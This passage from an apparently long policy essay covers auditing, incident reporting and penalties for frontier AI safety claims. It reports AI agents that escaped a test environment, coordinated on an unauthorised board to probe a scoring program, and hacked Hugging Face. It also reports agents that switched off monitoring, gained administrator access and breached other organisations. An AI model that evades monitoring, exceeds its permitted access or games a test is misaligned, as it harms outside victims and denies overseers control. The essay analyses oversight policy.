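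Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. She wants companies and governments to pay evaluators from a shared fund, an idea Anthropic has endorsed. A rating agency could earn fees from thousands of bonds, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. This makes the problem worse for AI auditors, since losing one client might mean losing a large part of their income.

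### A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the state regulator and 473 plants. About half the plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

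- the auditors were assigned to plants at random
- they received a fixed fee from a central fund
- other technical staff repeated some of their measurements
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

The old system had largely failed. Its auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

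Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest under the new one, so incompetence alone does not explain the false reports under the old one. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. A state that copied only the random assignment might get a much smaller improvement.

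### Applying the Gujarat rules to AI

Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Illinois will charge large developers a share of what it costs the state to run the act, and a similar levy could pay auditors. A state could also reward accuracy. Illinois bans developers from tying fees to an audit's results, but a state could still pay a bonus to auditors whose findings, good or bad for the company, were confirmed when someone else repeated the work.

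Random assignment would have fewer auditors to draw from than in Gujarat. If only three organisations can judge advanced virology tests, and one has worked for the company before, the state has two to choose from. But the developer would no longer choose its own auditor. Auditors would also need a legal right of access, because the pressure Saurous described concerns permission to continue the work as well as money.

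Back-checks suit cyber claims best because an official can rerun an attack on a simulated network and compare the results. Suppose an audit relies on 40 such results and four are wrong. If the state repeated eight at random, it would have a 61% chance of including at least one of the four. Over two such audits, the chance of repeating at least one wrong result would be about 85%, which would give an auditor who knew this good reason to be careful.

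Biological findings are harder to check this way. The pollution auditors measured a physical quantity, so a second reading taken soon afterwards should have been similar. Expert ratings can differ widely even when everyone is honest, as happened with Anthropic's three chemists. If a back-check panel disagreed with the first panel, the regulator couldn't assume that either had been dishonest. It could at least check that the sessions took place, that the experts had the stated time and tools, and that the report included every rating.

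The trial also tested auditors who were hiding something they could have measured properly. It offers no remedy for cases where an honest auditor's test can't detect the danger.

### Who could do the work

Illinois state representative Daniel Didech has argued that enough auditors exist, pointing to specialist firms and the large international accounting firms (Rewind 93.5, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). He is probably right about the audit that Illinois requires, because accountants know how to compare records with a written policy and test whether a committee really has the power to stop a release.

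Checking whether a misuse claim is true takes different people from those who audit a company's governance. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare governance audits with audits of a company's models in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Governance audits rely on established methods and stay useful for longer. Model audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost more and need scarce specialists.

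Most of those specialists work for the companies being audited. Hatheway writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs in America go straight into the private sector, which pays far more than universities can. An audit team would also need virologists who understand what a novice finds difficult to assess biological claims, and people who can attack a defended network to assess cyber claims.

Independence rules will shrink this small pool further. AB 1405 bars auditors from evaluating their own earlier work, so an organisation that ran a developer's biology tests before release could not carry out a covered audit of them afterwards. The rule is a good one, but when only a few groups can do the tests, each one a developer hires as a tester leaves fewer to audit the results. A regulator could reserve at least one qualified team for audits and pay it to stay out of the companies' own testing.

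Auditors may also need security clearances, because governments keep some of what they know about weapons and hacking secret. Without that information, an auditor may not know which route to serious harm is the easiest. American states can't grant federal clearances, and a private auditor needs a federal sponsor to get one. The most practical arrangement may be for cleared government scientists to test the sensitive parts while a private auditor examines the company's records and interviews its staff. The auditor would then have to rely on the scientists' conclusion without seeing all their evidence.

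The regulators need expertise too. Illinois will send its audit reports to an emergency management agency and an attorney general's office, neither of which was set up to assess language models. The agency can recover its costs from the developers, so money may be less of a problem than hiring. Without at least a few scientists of its own, the agency would struggle to notice when auditors had written a good report but asked the wrong questions.

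### Objections to compulsory audits

The Business Software Alliance argues that rules for AI auditors are premature because the methods are still developing. It points out that SB 813 sets no minimum experience for an independent verification organization (IVO) and doesn't require anyone to validate its methods. This objection is serious if auditors must certify that a model is safe using a single test, but much weaker if they only check whether a company ran the tests it reported, on the version it named, and got the results it published. Auditors could start with those checks while scientists improve the tests, and the law requires California to review its criteria regularly.

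Yearly audits may also be too infrequent. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come about every 110 days, so a company might release three models between audits. More frequent audits would take up more of the safety team's time. One compromise would be a full audit each year and a short check of every major release, focused on what had changed.

Companies also worry about leaks. Illinois lets a developer restrict copying and even note-taking, and require auditors to read documents on its premises. These rules lower the risk, but an auditor who can't take notes on a long set of test transcripts will find it hard to support her conclusions, and nobody will be able to check her work later. Instead of letting developers restrict note-taking, the state could require them to keep a sealed copy of the auditor's notes.

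False reassurance is harder to prevent. The public may read "substantially complied" as "safe", although the auditor never tested the model. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organisations tend to do the minimum when they undergo an assessment only to satisfy a law. Bauer-Kahan worries about tests that companies run for show, but thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them. Both could be right, since a demanding rule raises the minimum but gives organisations no reason to exceed it. Stating plainly on the audit report's first page what the auditor did not examine would help more than a disclaimer at the end.

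Cooley warns developers that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. For regulators, that is partly the purpose. But the risk also gives companies a reason to prefer auditors who write little down, which is another argument for letting the state choose the auditors.

Finally, companies fear that each state will demand a different audit. Levi and colleagues describe the state laws as a growing patchwork, though OpenAI supported the Illinois bill and sees the three states' laws as the start of a national framework. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own if the federal law is at least substantially equivalent and requires independent audits. California must try to accept audits that companies have already had for similar purposes. A single audit could therefore serve several states if it met the strictest of their rules.

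## Incidents, false claims and penalties

Events after a release can show whether a developer's claims were true. If a customer uses a model in an attack, or a developer's own agents break into someone else's computers, investigators can compare what happened with what the company said. But they can do this only if the company notices the incident and tells someone. American reporting laws also don't cover many of the incidents that would reveal most about misuse.

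### Which incidents developers must report

In California, frontier developers have 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Illinois allows 72 hours, or 24 in an emergency, and its attorney general gets the report too. Both laws cover roughly the same incidents:

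- certain cases of unauthorised access to a model's weights
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls.

If the police arrested a man who had spent a month getting weapons advice from a chatbot but had not yet made anything, the developer would probably not have to report it, because nobody was hurt and the model deceived nobody. The developer would probably not have to report a customer's universal jailbreak either, though both would be strong evidence against a safeguard claim.

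The EU's Code of Practice covers more kinds of harm. Signatories must tell the AI Office within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, or within two days if the model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But the Code's deadlines also depend on actual harm, so a foiled plot might go unreported in Europe.

All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident. In Illinois, the 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred. A company that monitors its models badly will learn of incidents later and can report them later without breaking the law. California's November recommendations would cut the 15 days to 48 hours, but this would not help with an incident the company has not noticed.

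Employees may know about a problem that the company hasn't reported. California bans retaliation against staff who disclose catastrophic risks or violations of the act, and lets them sue over it. However, the ban protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It would not cover a virologist hired as a contractor to test a model, or a marketing employee who knew that a safety statement was false. CalMatters reports that the state's experts want to protect contractors and former employees too. Illinois also bans retaliation, and large developers there must give staff a way to report concerns anonymously within the company, according to National Law Review.

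### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cyber abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. According to City & State Pennsylvania (2026), the models got out of a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, and it announced this the next day.

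On 26 August, OpenAI published its report alongside separate ones from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

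Outsiders could check some of these findings more easily than others. Hugging Face had records from its own servers and published a technical timeline, so investigators did not have to rely on OpenAI to establish that the attack took place. METR's conclusion about the agents' motives is harder to check because it depends on the agents' messages and reasoning, which another investigator could see only with OpenAI's cooperation or a court order.

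The attack called into question at least two assurances, that the test environment was isolated and that people were watching. In a letter to OpenAI on 4 August, a coalition of state attorneys general complained that the company had never confirmed the environment was isolated, and added, "It was not" (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack.

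Monitoring may be weak in other tests too. METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they are testing, or on prompts to restrain them (Johnson, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, 2026). In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). An auditor should therefore confirm that monitoring exists and test whether it works.

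The attack is weaker evidence about misuse by customers. Nobody asked the agents to attack Hugging Face, and California alleges that OpenAI deliberately removes or leaves out its product safeguards when it experiments with models, so the attack does not show that a criminal could have got the same help from ChatGPT. It does provide evidence about capability, because the target was a real company. An auditor reviewing GPT-5.6 Sol's placement below OpenAI's Critical level should ask what that model contributed to the attack, and whether the tests behind the placement used hundreds of agents working together.

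### The Medicare portal and other late disclosures

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August, and the Australian government was not told until September. California alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites that month.

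California's 15-day deadline would not have shortened the gap between June and August, because OpenAI did not yet know about the access. Even after OpenAI found out, the deadline might not have applied, since the access apparently caused no death or injury. In September, Governor Newsom asked officials whether the state should expand the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control incidents like those reported this year.

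Anthropic's tests, like OpenAI's, reached real systems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations, the earliest in April, Anadolu Agency reported. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* notes that companies often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months later, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing incidents and promised to favour transparency "even when significance is uncertain." An auditor could check this promise by comparing the incidents and dates in the company's internal log with its published disclosures.

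The delays are a reason to ask for the original records behind misuse claims, because the same companies decide which biology and cyber results to publish. The delays don't show that any particular result is false.

### Documented attempts at misuse

There is very little public evidence on biological misuse. California Governor Newsom's September order refers to "apparent attempts by individuals to use AI products to create bioweapons", but it doesn't name the people or the products, or explain how the attempts were discovered. Such a case would support a safeguard claim if a filter blocked every request and the company reported the user, but would refute one if police found the plan on a suspect's laptop after the product had given months of helpful answers.

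Cyber cases are better documented, mostly by the developers themselves. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic reported that a group it identified as Chinese state-sponsored had used Claude against about 30 organisations and succeeded in a small number of cases. It estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. Anthropic detected the operation in September 2025, then banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations.

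The model carried out attacks it should have refused. Account monitoring eventually caught the group, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. To judge these safeguards, a regulator would therefore need to know how much the attackers had achieved before the company banned them, not just whether it did.

An attack like this might also fall outside SB 53's narrow cyber provision, because people made the critical decisions.

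### What a regulator could learn from account records

When a company bans an account for biological or cyber misuse, its records should show when the suspicious requests began, which ones the model answered, which safeguard reacted and when the ban took effect. The regulator could then calculate how long attackers typically stayed active and how much help they got, and check whether the company warned the police or the victims. According to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit about a school shooting that OpenAI failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT. That case doesn't involve biology or hacking, but it also concerns what a company must do once it has a warning.

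A list of banned accounts omits everyone the company missed, so a low number could mean either that few people attempted misuse or that the monitoring is poor. Covert testing could help distinguish the two. For example, if a company catches 12 of a regulator's 20 secret test accounts (60%) and bans 30 real attackers over the same period, the best estimate is that about 50 attackers tried (30 / 0.6). With only 20 test accounts, the 95% range is wide, about 38 to 78. The estimate also assumes that real attackers are as easy to catch as the testers, and skilled ones are probably harder.

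These records contain private conversations, most of them innocent, so a regulator should see only flagged accounts or a sample with names removed. For open-weight models that people run on their own computers, the developer has no such records.

### Fines for false statements

California and Illinois ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework. Both states have the same good-faith exemption. Only the attorney general can bring a case for a false statement, so a victim or a rival company can't sue under these acts.

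The European Commission can fine a developer that breaks its duties under the AI Act, refuses access for an evaluation, or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request. It can do so whether the developer acted intentionally or negligently.

The table compares the maximum fines with the revenue of two companies. One has revenue of $500 million a year, the states' threshold. The other has $20 billion, roughly the annualised revenue OpenAI reached in 2025, according to Sherwood News.

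| Law | Maximum fine | At $500 million revenue | At $20 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| Illinois SB 315, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| Illinois SB 315, later violations | $3 million each | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least 3% | 3%, or $600 million |

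A company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. If a false statement brought a release forward by one day, the extra sales could easily exceed a $1 million fine. A state would have to impose 600 such fines to match the European maximum in the table. Large developers probably worry more about a court order that changes how they work, or about internal documents coming out in court.

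### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites in its caption the state's public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices in any industry. No court has ruled on the allegations.

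Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models "under strict control and with constant oversight". He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that he also accuses the company of failing to run the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework.

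According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were self-reported incidents, not confirmed cyberattacks. The state also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. If true, this matters for misuse too, because filters on a closed model can't stop someone who is able to copy the weights.

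Bonta served a subpoena on 30 September and alleges that OpenAI gave him little besides public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications". OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed his office several times (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). It also says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. Anthropic's breaches support the claim that the problem is widespread, but that would not excuse a misleading statement about OpenAI's own tests.

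The state wants a court order requiring safer testing, any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of the two named defendants. The total penalty will depend heavily on how the court defines a violation. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be $400,000. If it counted each customer misled by a statement, and there were 100,000 of them, the total would be $500 million.

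The evidence from the case may be more useful to regulators than the money. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the exchange of evidence required before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. The state could obtain records that OpenAI has withheld so far, although much of the evidence might stay secret if the case settles.

### Other actions over safety claims

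Reuters describes California's lawsuit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. Alabama is investigating whether OpenAI violated its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The subpoena from the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) refers to OpenAI's blog post about the incident as it stood on 6 August. Specifying the date is sensible because a company can edit a web page after investigators start asking about it.

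Florida sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it had concealed serious risks of ChatGPT, including risks to children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight more states filed lawsuits on 14 October. These cases are about harm to ChatGPT's users, but they show that states can challenge safety promises without a special AI law.

The closest thing to a test of SB 53's rules came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with High cyber capability. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from acting deceptively or hiding its abilities. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed the group's reading of the framework. A court would have to decide what the framework required before deciding whether OpenAI had complied.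 Any ambiguity in the framework, which OpenAI wrote, would make a violation harder to prove.

### Why falsity is hard to prove

Small changes in wording can make a claim much harder to disprove. The examples in the table are invented.

| Statement | What would prove it false |
|---|---|
| "The model cannot help an amateur make a known weapon." | A convincing demonstration that it can |
| "We found no indication that it can." | A company record of such an indication from before the statement |
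| "We believe the risk is low." | Evidence that the company believed otherwise |
| "Staff monitored every test run." | Logs of a run that nobody monitored |

The second and third statements could be true even if the model is dangerous, because they describe the company's evidence and beliefs. Anthropic says it sees "no indication" that Opus 5.5 can develop novel offensive capabilities, and a later attack using such a capability would not by itself make that statement false. A regulator would have to show that Anthropic had seen warning signs when it published the statement. The regulator might also argue that the tests were too weak to find anything, but Anthropic could then rely on the good-faith exemption.

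Hedging is often honest, but a ban on false statements also encourages vague claims, just as the duty to follow a published framework encourages vague commitments. A company that reports a specific result, such as that its model solved none of 60 puzzles with 50 million tokens per attempt, takes a greater legal risk than one that says only that its tests raised no concerns.

Vague thresholds cause a similar problem. If a trial found that a model doubled amateurs' success rate from 5% to 10%, experts could disagree about whether this was the significant help that CB-1 describes, and a court might find the company's choice reasonable. Lawyers could argue just as much over the word "many" in OpenAI's definition of Critical.

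Even after an attack, the state would have to show what the model contributed. The attacker may have used several models and a search engine, and may have had years of training. The company may also have changed its filters since making its safety claim, so investigators would need to know which version the attacker used. Investigators might never find out if the company had not kept the old version and the account records.

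Claims about monitoring and containment are easier to test because they can be checked against company logs and the accounts of outside victims. This may help explain why California's case focuses on what OpenAI said about its own testing.
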